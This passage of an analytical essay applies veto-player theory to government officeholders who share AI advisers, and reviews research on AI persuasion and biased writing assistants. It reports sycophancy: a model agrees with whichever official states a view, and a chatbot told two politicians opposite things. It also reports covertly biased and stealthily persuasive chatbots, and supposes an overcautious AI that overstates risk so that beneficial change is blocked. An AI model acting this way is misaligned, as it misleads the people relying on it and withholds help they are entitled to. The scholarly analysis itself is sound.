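Coan and Surden connect the reversals to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Their evidence is ambiguous, because a model is sometimes right to change its answer when given a good argument. It also comes from older models, GPT-4 (2023) and Claude 3 Opus (2024). But Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, describe sycophancy as a failure that AI companies still struggle to suppress.

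Sycophancy has an odd benefit for the separation of powers, because it preserves disagreements between officeholders. Suppose an agency lawyer tells a model that a statute lets the agency regulate delivery drones, and an aide to a hostile Senate committee tells the same model that it doesn't. Each asks whether their reading is sound. A sycophantic model will agree with both, so the agency and the committee will remain as far apart as they began, and each can still block the other. If the model instead gave both its own best reading, and they believed it, their positions would move closer together.

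Sycophancy has this benefit only when users already hold a view and reveal it. Clerks who ask a neutral question all get the model's default answer. Sycophancy also doesn't catch mistakes, because the model tells whichever side has misread the statute that it is right. If developers manage to train sycophancy out of their models, the models will advise each office better, but the offices will have one less reason to disagree.

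### Which answers converge

Leading models agree most on questions with a settled answer. They mostly give the same facts and the same standard readings of well-known law, and when one is wrong, the others are often wrong too. They also tend to frame material the same way by default, such as in what they describe as a document's main subject, though there is less evidence for this.

Answers diverge in close legal cases, on contested political questions, and when a policy has competing aims. They can diverge on almost anything once users state their own position in the question. Two committees that ask what a farm subsidy will cost will probably get similar figures, whether or not those figures are correct. If they ask whether the subsidy is worth the money, and each makes clear what it hopes to hear, they may well get opposite answers.

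## What happens to the number of veto players when all take the same advice?

Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each ask the same AI system how dangerous a pesticide is, and each believes the answer. All three keep their legal vetoes, but in Tsebelis's theory a veto affects policy only if its holder wants something different from the other holders. A constitution can therefore list three veto players when only one or two affect policy. Whether shared advice reduces the number that affect policy depends on why the players disagreed before they received it.

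### Circles and triangles

Most laws have several settings, unlike the thermostat in the shared house, so Tsebelis draws policies on a plane. If a bill sets a tax rate and a hospital budget, one axis shows the tax rate and the other shows the budget. Every possible version of the bill is a point on the plane. Each veto player has a favourite point and, of any two versions, prefers the one nearer to it.

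An indifference circle shows which policies a player will accept. It is centred on the player's favourite point and passes through the status quo. The player prefers every point inside the circle to the status quo, likes every point outside it less, and is indifferent between the status quo and points on the circle. The winset is the area where all the players' circles overlap.

With three veto players, the core is the triangle whose corners are their favourite points. If the status quo lies inside the triangle, moving it in any direction takes it further from at least one player's favourite point, and that player will veto the move. When there is only one thing to decide, the circles become intervals and the triangle becomes the stretch between the two outermost favourite points, as in the thermostat example.

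The circles depend on a strong assumption, that players care equally about each part of the bill and can't trade favours. Ganghof (2003) points out in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that even many veto players could easily agree if each cared about a different part. For example, a president who cares only about hospitals and a chamber that cares only about tax can each give way on the other's issue.

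Each new veto player adds a circle, which can shrink the overlap or leave it unchanged but never enlarge it. Until 1987, for example, every government in what is now the European Union could in practice veto its legislation. Then the member states introduced qualified majority voting, hundreds of new laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years.

Greater distance between the veto players also tends to shrink the overlap, but the evidence for this is weaker. In a study of sixteen European countries, Tsebelis found fewer significant labour laws where the veto players were ideologically further apart. According to Ganghof, the most divided governments passed only about one labour law fewer than single-party governments, and the result is not statistically significant without four unusual cases.

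### The absorption rule

To count a country's veto players, Tsebelis starts with the bodies named in the constitution, such as a president and two chambers. If a stable coalition controls a chamber, he replaces the chamber with the coalition's parties, since the majority needs all of them. In Germany, this might mean two governing parties in the lower house, plus a third if the upper house's majority depends on it. Finally, he removes any veto player whose veto makes no difference.

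This last step uses the absorption rule. A veto player is absorbed if its favourite policy lies inside the core of the others. On a line, that means between two of them, where Omar was in the shared house. On a plane with three other players, it means inside their triangle. (In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the rule removed only players with identical positions, so the later version removes many more.)

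The proof, which Tsebelis credits to Macartan Humphreys, works by contradiction. Suppose a new veto player, Ana, is inside the triangle but is not absorbed. Then there must be some proposal that all the existing players prefer to the status quo and Ana does not. If we draw a straight line from the status quo to that proposal, and a boundary at right angles through its midpoint, each player is on the side of the option they prefer. So the existing players are all on one side, and Ana is on the other. But if all three corners of a triangle are on one side of a straight boundary, so is everything inside it. Ana therefore can't be on the other side, and no such proposal can exist.

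The same thing happens with the thermostat. Ruth, who prefers 19 degrees, and Jan, who prefers 23, would both agree to raise it from 17 to 20.5, because their preferences are both above the midpoint of 18.75. Omar prefers 20, which is between theirs and so also above the midpoint, so he will agree too.

Tsebelis uses the rule to explain an episode in France. When President François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority in parliament, he refused to sign its ordinances, which are measures the government issues itself. The majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, which he couldn't veto. If the president had been from the majority's own side, the choice of route would hardly have mattered, because his veto would have changed nothing.

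An AI system can't count as a veto player here, since nobody needs its agreement. It can affect the number of veto players only by changing what the people with vetoes want.

### Three veto players and one adviser

Suppose a law restricts a pesticide on a scale from 0 (no restriction) to 10 (a ban), and it currently stands at 5. The president, the Senate and the House each have a veto, ignoring overrides for now. What each one wants has two parts:

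preferred policy = value position + correction for believed effects

The value position is how strict a player would want the law to be if the official estimate of the pesticide's harm were right. The correction is how much stricter or looser the player would want it because they think the estimate is wrong.

The president, Senate and House have value positions of 4, 5 and 6, so they weigh farming against health in much the same way. But the president thinks the official estimate greatly exaggerates the harm (−3), the Senate accepts it (0), and the House thinks it greatly understates the harm (+3). Adding these adjustments to their value positions gives preferred laws of 1, 5 and 9. The president refuses anything stricter than 5 and the House refuses anything looser, so the law stays at 5.

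Then all three consult the same AI system, which rates the pesticide as somewhat more harmful than the official estimate does, and each adopts a correction of +2. They now want 6, 7 and 8. The president will accept anything between 5 and 7, and the other two will accept everything in that range, so any policy within it can pass.

If the AI system is right, everyone gains from a change that their old disagreement would have blocked. But suppose the pesticide is slightly less harmful than the official estimate, and the true correction is −1. Then the policies that would serve the three players best are 3, 4 and 5, and moving the law from 5 to 6 harms all of them, even though they agreed to it unanimously. They were also all wrong before they consulted the AI system, but in different directions, and their vetoes kept the law at 5. Three well-informed players would also have left it there, because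 the House would have refused to go lower.

Finally, suppose their values also merge at 5. With the shared correction of +2, all three want 7, and anything between 5 and 9 can pass.

| | President | Senate | House | Core | Can replace a status quo of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate beliefs | 1 | 5 | 9 | 1 to 9 | Nothing |
| Shared correction of +2 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 to 8 | Anything between 5 and 7 |
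| True correction of −1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 to 5 | Nothing |
| Shared correction of +2 and shared values | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 only | Anything between 5 and 9 |

The Senate is always between the other two players, so it was absorbed before anyone consulted an AI system. When the players share beliefs, there are still two effective veto players, but the distance between them falls from eight points to two. The number falls to one only if their values also converge.

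### Disagreements that shared advice leaves alone

The distance between two veto players is the difference in their values plus the difference in their beliefs, ignoring the sign of the total. The president and the House were two points apart in values and six in beliefs, so the distance between them fell by three-quarters once they held the same beliefs about the pesticide.

If the three veto players had disagreed only about values, sharing an adviser would not have reduced their disagreement. Suppose all three had accepted the official estimate from the start and wanted 4, 5 and 6. A shared correction of +2 would move them to 6, 7 and 8, as far apart as before. But the status quo of 5 would no longer be in the core, so any policy between 5 and 7 could pass. Policy can therefore change without veto players becoming more alike, as long as they all end up on the same side of the status quo.

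Shared beliefs can even move veto players' positions further apart. Suppose the president's correction had been +1 and the House's −1, with the Senate still at 0. All three would have wanted 5, but for different reasons. Once they agreed about the harm, their different values would have left the president and the House two points apart.

(The arithmetic also assumes that the same news moves everyone equally. A chamber that cares mainly about health might react more strongly to bad news about the pesticide than a president who cares mainly about farm incomes, and the distance between them would then shrink less.)

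So the effect of shared advice should vary by subject. Tsebelis notes that social democrats and Christian democrats may agree on pension reform but not on whether education should be religious. An AI system might settle an argument between them about what a pension reform would cost, but it seems unlikely to settle one about religious schools.

Shared advice can also stop change. Suppose the three want 6, 7 and 8, and the law is still at 5. None of them can gain more than three points, which the House would get if the law moved to 8. If an overcautious AI system warns that the disruption from any change would be as bad as moving four points away from what they want, all three will refuse every proposal, even those that would help them. But one veto player with an overcautious adviser would have been enough to block the change. Sharing the adviser therefore matters less here than for a harmful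 change, which can pass only if every veto player accepts it.

### Tax cuts and rivalry

Ganghof describes a case in which veto players' beliefs seem to have converged long before AI advice existed. He uses it to challenge Tsebelis's assumption that policy preferences are fixed. He argues that politicians favour whatever tax rate they believe will bring economic growth or help them win office, so the rate they want can change when those beliefs do.

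In 1986 the United States cut taxes on companies and high earners, which put other rich countries under pressure to follow. Hallerberg and Basinger found that countries with several veto players made smaller cuts, as Tsebelis's theory predicts. But the Labour governments of Australia and New Zealand cut about as much as Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives in Britain, although they didn't generally favour tax cuts for the rich. Ganghof thinks the only satisfactory explanation is that finance ministers had changed their beliefs about what different tax rates would achieve. If that was enough to unite left and right across countries, it should also have united the veto players within each country, making their number irrelevant. He cites his own research and the example of Australia, whose Senate could have vetoed the cuts.

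This is the closest precedent for the pesticide example, but it's imperfect. The finance ministers were responding to a real change in the world economy, and they would have felt its effects whatever their advisers told them.

The same argument makes the theory difficult to test. Nobody can observe a politician's preferred policy directly, so researchers infer it from the behaviour they are trying to explain, or from experts' ratings of parties on a left-right scale. Ganghof doubts that the study of labour laws could have refuted the theory, because researchers could have blamed any failure on the ratings. Anyone trying to measure the effect of AI on the separation of powers will have a similar problem. If the Senate stops opposing the president's bills, its members may have changed their minds or just given up.

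Rivalry can keep a veto effective even after beliefs have converged. Tsebelis assumes that veto players accept any improvement on the status quo, however small. But voters tend to reward governments for getting things done, so an opposition party may refuse a small improvement to deny the government a success. Ganghof measures this with a sacrifice ratio:

sacrifice ratio = greatest distance from its favourite that a player will accept ÷ distance of the status quo from its favourite

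In Tsebelis's theory the ratio is 1. Suppose the president's opponents control the House, which shares the AI system's belief about the pesticide and wants 8. The status quo of 5 is three points away. With a ratio of 0.6, the House will accept a law up to 1.8 points from the one it wants, so it will insist on at least 6.2. The president will accept up to 7, so they can make a deal. With a ratio of 0.3, the House will insist on at least 7.1, and the law will stay at 5 even though the House and the president agree about the facts and both want a stricter law.

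The effect of rivalry depends on who holds the veto. Small parties have often held the balance of power in the Australian Senate, and Ganghof argues that they have little reason to sabotage a government they have no chance of replacing. He also suggests that rivalry can affect beliefs, because people tend to reason towards the conclusions they want. An opposition party could read the same AI-generated estimate as the government and find reasons to doubt it.

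### Agreement inside a chamber

The discussion so far assumes that the Senate has a single opinion, although senators often disagree. Shared advice may also affect how much a chamber's members agree with each other, which Tsebelis calls cohesion.

Under simple majority rule, a divided chamber is often easier to satisfy, because a proposal that one majority would reject may appeal to another. Tsebelis works out how far this can go. Let C be the chamber's central point and d the distance from C to the status quo. Every policy that some majority prefers to the status quo is within a distance of d + 2r from C. Here r is the radius of the "yolk", a circle around C that is usually small and gets smaller as the members' positions draw together. So if shared advice makes the members more alike without moving C, fewer changes may be possible. (This applies to policies with two or more parts. On a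 line, only the middle member's position matters.)

A supermajority rule has the opposite effect. Suppose a chamber has five members who want 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the status quo is 3.5, and four of them must agree to change it. The members at 5, 7 and 9 want to go higher, but the member at 3 prefers the status quo, so they are one vote short. Now suppose that different beliefs account for half of each member's distance from the centre, and shared advice removes that half. The members now want 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the centre is still 5. The member who moved from 3 to 4 becomes the fourth vote, and anything between 3.5 and 4.5 can pass.

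This matters for the US Senate, where ending a filibuster, a delaying tactic that can stop a bill from reaching a vote, takes 60 of the 100 votes. David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many significant laws when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers as when control was divided. Tsebelis attributes this to the filibuster, which usually forces the majority to win over some of the minority whoever is president. But Sarah Binder measured significant laws as a share of those that might have passed, and found that divided control reduced that share.

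If Tsebelis is right, an AI system that senators from both parties rely on could allow more legislation to pass than one shared by the Senate and the White House. It could also weaken the president's veto. An override needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber, and members will reach that more easily if they agree with each other about the facts but not with the president.

### Courts as veto players

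A court that can strike down laws looks like an additional veto player, and in 2000 Tsebelis said it counts as one when it interprets the constitution. In France, governments of both left and right eventually copied the constitutional court's exact wording into their laws so that the court wouldn't strike them down.

According to Ganghof, Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* that courts usually make no difference. Politicians appoint judges partly for their known positions, so the judges' preferences should fall within the range of the politicians' own. Hönnige, Engst and colleagues attribute a stronger view to him, that courts are always absorbed, meaning that they never add a constraint on policy change.

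Brouard and Hönnige tested this in *Constitutional courts as veto players*, using data on the United States, France and Germany from 1974 to 2009. They found that courts were absorbed between 11% and 71% of the time, depending on the court's ideological makeup, who controlled the government and the legislative procedure. They conclude that courts are conditional veto players and a theory that leaves them out can give the wrong answer.

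Judges can also disagree with politicians who share their values. In Germany, both parties and judges accept that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. But parties have to balance this principle against budgets, elections and economic efficiency, so they nearly always favour some unequal treatment. The Constitutional Court has to ask what is legally defensible, and according to Ganghof it became a crucial veto player on tax. An AI system that gave both sides the same economic forecast wouldn't remove this difference, because they would still be answering different questions. The difference is more likely to disappear when an agency's lawyer and a judge's clerk both ask the AI system what a clause means.

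A court can gain an effective veto without any judge changing their mind. Add to the pesticide example a court that wants 5. While the president wants 1 and the House wants 9, the court is absorbed. Once the president, the Senate and the House share the AI system's belief and want 6, 7 and 8, the court is outside their range, and it becomes the only body that wants to stop a stricter law. If the judges then consult the same system and also add 2, the court moves to 7, and its veto stops mattering again. Federal judges use AI less than Congress and the executive do, so for the moment shared advice might make American courts more of an obstacle. (Real judges are supposed to ask whether a restriction is lawful, not whether they would have chosen it.)

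According to Tsebelis's later chapter *Constitutional Rigidity and Judicial Independence*, an independent court needs both preferences that differ from the government's and discretion, which is the room judges have to decide before politicians can agree to overrule them. If a court's reading of a statute falls inside the core of the legislative veto players, they can't agree on a new law to reverse it. But a court that wants the same thing as the government has no reason to use its discretion.

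In the pesticide example, shared advice reduces the court's discretion. When the politicians wanted 1, 5 and 9, the court could interpret the statute to mean anything from 1 to 9 without provoking a new law. Once shared advice moves them to 6, 7 and 8, the safe range is only from 6 to 8. If the court prefers 5, its best option is to settle for 6. So a court that doesn't share the politicians' advice may disagree with them more and be less able to interpret the law as it prefers.

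Something like this seems to have happened in Europe. According to Tsebelis, the European Court of Justice made its most important decisions while member states needed unanimity to legislate, and its role declined once they could legislate by qualified majority. Judges have more freedom when they rule on the constitution, because amending it usually takes the agreement of more veto players than passing a law. But Tsebelis warns that a court that constantly relies on the constitution may prompt politicians to reconsider its role.

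Tsebelis tested the effect of courts' discretion using constitutional cases from 2003 in thirty democracies. Courts struck down more of the sitting government's decisions where the constitution was harder to amend (p = 0.038). He also expected these courts to differ more from one another, since some would agree with their governments and some wouldn't, but the evidence for that was not statistically significant (p = 0.268). The data are thin, and the courts in Italy, Canada and Romania ruled against the government in every case included, while those in Israel and India did so in none. He left out the judges' own preferences because in most countries nobody can measure them, so the test doesn't cover the effect of their distance from the government's.

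If courts overruled the government less often, that would not show that judges had lost their independence. In Tsebelis's model, a government that knew exactly what its judges would accept would normally write every law to fit, leaving the judges nothing to strike down. Courts mostly overrule governments that have misjudged what the judges will accept. If an agency's lawyers can test a draft regulation on the same AI system that the judges' clerks use, they should make that mistake less often. The court would then overrule the agency less, either because the judges had come to agree with it or because the agency had learned what the judges wanted and written its regulations to match.

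## Does shared AI advice change what officeholders want, or only what they believe?

The president and the House could agree about the pesticide's harm and still want different laws, because their values differed. So it matters whether an AI adviser changes only officeholders' beliefs or also their values.

A vote doesn't show whether an officeholder's goals or beliefs have changed. Suppose a member of the House wanted a pesticide restriction of 6 and, after using a chatbot for a month, votes for 8. She may now think the pesticide is more dangerous, or she may care less about farmers. The difference might show only years later, in whether she goes back to 6 if new research clears the pesticide.

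Real cases are just as hard to interpret. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs whose sizes puzzled economists. Observers worked out a formula that produced the numbers, and it matched the one several chatbots give when asked how to fix a trade deficit, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Germany and Switzerland, admits that nobody can prove the connection. Trump had favoured tariffs for decades, so even if a chatbot was involved, it would have supplied the tariff rates rather than made him want tariffs.

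### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could separate changes in values from changes in beliefs by asking officeholders the same questions before and after they receive advice. Before consulting anyone, each officeholder would say how strict a pesticide law should be if the pesticide is harmless, if the official estimate of its harm is right, and if the true harm is twice that estimate. They would also say how harmful they think the pesticide is. Half of them would then prepare their decision on the law with a shared AI system and half with their usual advisers, and everyone would answer again. A change in how harmful they think the pesticide is would be a change in belief, while a change in how strict they want the law to be at a given level of harm would be a change in values.

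Suppose the House member's rule is to want 6 if the official estimate of the harm is right and 8 if the harm is double that. She trusts the estimate at first, so she wants 6, and after using the AI system she wants 8. If she now thinks the harm is double the estimate, her beliefs explain the whole change. If she thinks it is one and a half times the estimate, her old rule gives 7, and the other point must come from a change in her rule. The researchers could then correct any false claims the system had made and see how much of the change went away. With officials from several branches, they could also check whether the officials' rules had moved closer together or only their estimates of the harm.

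Nobody seems to have run this experiment on officeholders, and its results wouldn't be conclusive. People who want a strict law have a motive to report that the harm is large, so their values can affect their answers about facts. A rule can also reflect unstated beliefs, such as how easily farmers could switch to another pesticide.

Research on bail comes closer than most to answering this question. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review studies of judges and of the software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. In one of these studies, by Kleinberg and colleagues, the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. A strict judge may jail more people than a lenient one because their values differ, but both should release the safest defendants first. Yet judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly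 the same rate as those with a 48% risk, which strictness alone can't explain. Rambachan reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted, and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes about risk. Better advice could correct such mistakes without changing anyone's values.

### What people take from a conversation

AI systems can change people's opinions about policy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved agreement by about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral topic. Champion debaters, who had chosen the issues and could win a £1,000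 prize, moved it by 8.3 points, and random members of the public by 4.7.

The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than the human debaters because they made more factual claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments that also found factual detail more effective than tailoring messages to the listener, although the evidence on tailoring is mixed.

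This suggests that the conversations mainly changed beliefs. Someone who hears 37 claims about rent control and changes her mind has probably revised her view of what rent control does. But the experiments measured agreement with a policy, which also depends on values. A long list of benefits to tenants might make her care more about tenants, too.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured beliefs directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and a later correction reversed the increase. A false belief that officeholders pick up from a shared AI adviser may therefore be correctable, provided that someone notices the error and tells them.

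Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something nearer to everyday use. They assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that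 survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not shown up in the real world.

That reassurance applies less well to officeholders. Most people rarely ask a chatbot about economic policy, but a legislative aide may do so several times a day, and an aide who asks for the best case against a bill has started the open conversation herself. The fading may not help much either, because a senator may vote the week after a briefing, before its effect has worn off.

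People may also resist arguments less when they come from AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people debated questions like whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was AI argued back less and were more open to persuasion, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people are more receptive to the opposing side's case, and less hostile to that side, when they think the message comes from AI. An aide who would dismiss a memo from the other party might therefore consider the same points from a chatbot.

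AI advice may change how confident officeholders are in their views more than it changes the views themselves. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI could make people less sure of their political views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that they made people more sure. A less certain officeholder may give way sooner in a negotiation even if she still wants the same outcome.

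### Framing and drafting

Some effects are hard to explain as changes in belief. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Participants drew up a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and submitted a final version. The researchers had secretly instructed some of the chatbots to lean liberal or conservative. Democrats who got the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who got the liberal one raised education by 5 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

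The biased chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasized different things. The conservative one talked more about security and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one more about fairness. A mayor who reads about veterans' sacrifices learns very little about what the money would achieve, but she is reminded of something she already cared about and gives it more weight. If the reminder fades by the evening, it would be odd to say that her values have changed, but that becomes hard to deny if she gets the same reminder every working day for ten years.

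About half of the participants who used a biased chatbot noticed the bias, and noticing didn't seem to protect them, though the sample may have been too small to tell.

Fisher and colleagues also had participants discuss obscure topics, and the results suggest how a shared biased adviser might affect two parties. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot reduced support almost equally among Democrats (a coefficient of 1.44, where 0 means no effect) and Republicans (1.42), which would leave the gap between the parties about the same. On topics that conservatives usually support, the same chatbot increased support among Democrats (0.98) but had no clear effect on Republicans (0.19), who probably agreed with it already. That would narrow the gap.

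AI drafting can also shift opinions. In an early experiment reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side, and it moved both their posts and their answers to a later survey towards that side.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) followed this up in two experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which people wrote about standardised testing while an assistant suggested phrases in favour of it. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than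 those of people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggestions.

Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less, so new information can't be the whole explanation. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or have one side's arguments fresher in mind. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to find out which. Nobody knows how long the shift lasts, either. The second experiment's topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, which are policy questions that depend heavily on values. Opinions shifted there too, and warning people about the bias didn't help.

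Warnings work somewhat better against a chatbot that argues openly. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a short general warning offered some protection. So an agency lawyer who edits a Gemini draft of a regulation may be harder to protect with a warning than one who asks Gemini for its opinion.

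AI can make two offices' documents more alike before it changes anyone's mind. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people whose assistant was critical of social media wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those whose assistant was positive wrote more about global connection. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found a similar effect on style. Decker's study of Congress found a political tilt in AI-written speeches but not in bills.

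Readers may also misjudge writers who use AI. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that AI help systematically changes how readers see writers and their views. If two committees that use AI start to sound alike, this is weak evidence that they want the same things.

### Judges, cadets and ministers

The experiments on conversation and drafting mostly recruited ordinary people online. Most of the research on officials concerns judges who receive a risk score, a number that comes from a fairly simple statistical formula without a supporting argument.

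Judges treat these scores as one opinion among several. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the first randomised trial in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the software's recommendation followed it 70% of the time. Some of those decisions would have matched the recommendation anyway. Judges who saw it predicted who would reoffend no more or less accurately than those who didn't.

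Virginia introduced a score to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges there often overrode it and that its influence shrank over time, whereas growing dependence would be expected to increase it. When judges departed from the score, they showed leniency based on an offender's age, marital status and employment, but gave black offenders longer sentences. Judges may consider deterrence and punishment as well as risk, so a judge can accept the prediction and still think that a 19-year-old deserves another chance. The longer sentences for black offenders look more like prejudice, which the score didn't remove either.

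(Overriding isn't always a mistake. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the software, apparently because they noticed aggravating details that it couldn't see.)

Officials might also accept advice mainly when it suits them. In experiments where people received a prediction of a teacher's performance, they followed a prediction of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

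Veto players would stay apart if they accepted AI advice selectively. Suppose the House and the Senate accept the AI system's warning about the pesticide, but the president, who thought even the official estimate was exaggerated, ignores it. The House then wants 8, the Senate 7 and the president 1, so the law stays at 5 even though the shared advice changed the minds of two of the three.

Training and experience seem to make people harder to influence, which can make their judgments more or less accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that professionals who regularly make forecasts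 relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Unlike risk scores, chatbots supply reasons, and officeholders can use them much earlier in making a decision. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses chatbots, Claude in particular, for one to two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He asks for two or three further ideas, thinks about them and tries again, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister. A judge can override a risk score because she can see it, but it's much less clear what Wildberger would override, since the chatbot's contribution is spread through his own notes.

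AlgorithmWatch also asked a chatbot to advise two German politicians on AI regulation and to say which side the evidence favoured. It told the centre-left politician that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the centre-right one that it didn't, with "medium confidence" both times. This didn't happen in every test, but when it does, politicians don't need to be selective about the advice they accept, because each gets advice that suits them.

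### Why values might hold

An officeholder's aims depend partly on the people she answers to. A senator from a farming state faces the same voters after a chatbot briefs her, and her party can still back a rival at the next primary. Even if an AI system persuaded her that farmers deserve less help, she would have good reason to keep voting as before. Judges are constrained too, because they have to give legal reasons that a higher court may examine.

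Strong convictions are also harder to shift than opinions about unfamiliar subjects. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research that distinguishes ingrained attitudes, which are hard to change for long, from weaker ones that respond to evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites a finding that people are less prone to over-rely on automated advice when they must answer to others for their decisions, and suggests that this matters for judges and other visible or elected officials. Most legislative offices, however, face a lot of complex work and time pressure, both of which the paper notes make over-reliance more likely.

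Voters and party officials use chatbots too, so the pressure they put on officeholders could shift along with the officeholders themselves. The experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests this would happen slowly.

### How values might drift

The case for drift mostly concerns changes over years, but none of these experiments exposed people to AI for longer than eight weeks. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes drift on a small scale. People judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, and over hundreds of trials their own judgments became more biased. Judging faces is very different from judging policy, but a bill-drafting tool also offers hundreds of small corrections.

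There is very little direct evidence about moral values. The blog post *A Chatbot Changed People's Morals in One Conversation* (Intelligibberish, 2026) describes an experiment in which a single conversation with a chatbot changed people's moral evaluations for two weeks. The post is a secondhand account with a dramatic headline, and it shouldn't carry much weight until other researchers repeat the result.

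Loss of skill could also change what officeholders want. People often find out what they think by writing it down, and an aide who has always started from an AI draft may seldom have had to decide which considerations to include. According to AlgorithmWatch, researchers use the term "belief offloading" for the way regular chatbot use might shape people's later beliefs. It might also shape their sense of what matters, but this is speculation.

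An office's values can also change without anyone in it changing their mind. A senator relies on aides to decide which problems reach her desk and how to describe them. If older aides leave, and their replacements learned the job by asking Claude or ChatGPT what a good briefing should cover, the office may come to weigh issues as those models do, even if the senator's own values have not changed since her election. A before-and-after test of individuals would not detect this, because the aides tested before would have left.

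### From survey participants to officeholders

The shifts in these experiments, 13 points among paid volunteers and 1 point among people who seldom discuss economics, give no usable estimate of the effect on officeholders. The effect is probably much smaller on the issues that define a politician's career, because she has heard the arguments many times and changing her position would hurt her politically.

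Most government work concerns issues on which nobody has built a career. One of the obscure topics that Fisher and colleagues chose was the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law on which few people have a settled opinion. Congressional aides and agency staff regularly handle questions on which they, much like the volunteers, have few settled opinions, and they often do so in a hurry and out of public view. On such questions, shared AI advice will probably bring beliefs closer together, at least for long enough to affect a decision. It could also change which considerations people think about, and that may affect a bill's fine print more than anyone's deepest values do.

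## Do several bodies still catch errors when they rely on one source?

Hamilton hoped that separate bodies would catch each other's mistakes. If officeholders in every branch rely on one AI system, a single wrong answer can mislead them all, leaving no branch to catch the mistake. But an accurate system will correct mistakes that each branch would have made on its own, so sharing it could leave a government with more errors or fewer.

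Bodies can make errors in this sense only on questions with a right answer, such as whether a pesticide causes cancer or whether a bill's wording leaves a loophole. Vermeule (2011), in *Second Opinions and Institutional Design*, treats vetoes as a way of getting a second opinion on such questions. He assumes that the bodies giving the opinions want the same things and differ only in what they know. That assumption fits courts and expert agencies better than legislatures, which often bargain between opposing interests, though Vermeule thinks even rival parties share many aims.

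### Condorcet's jury theorem

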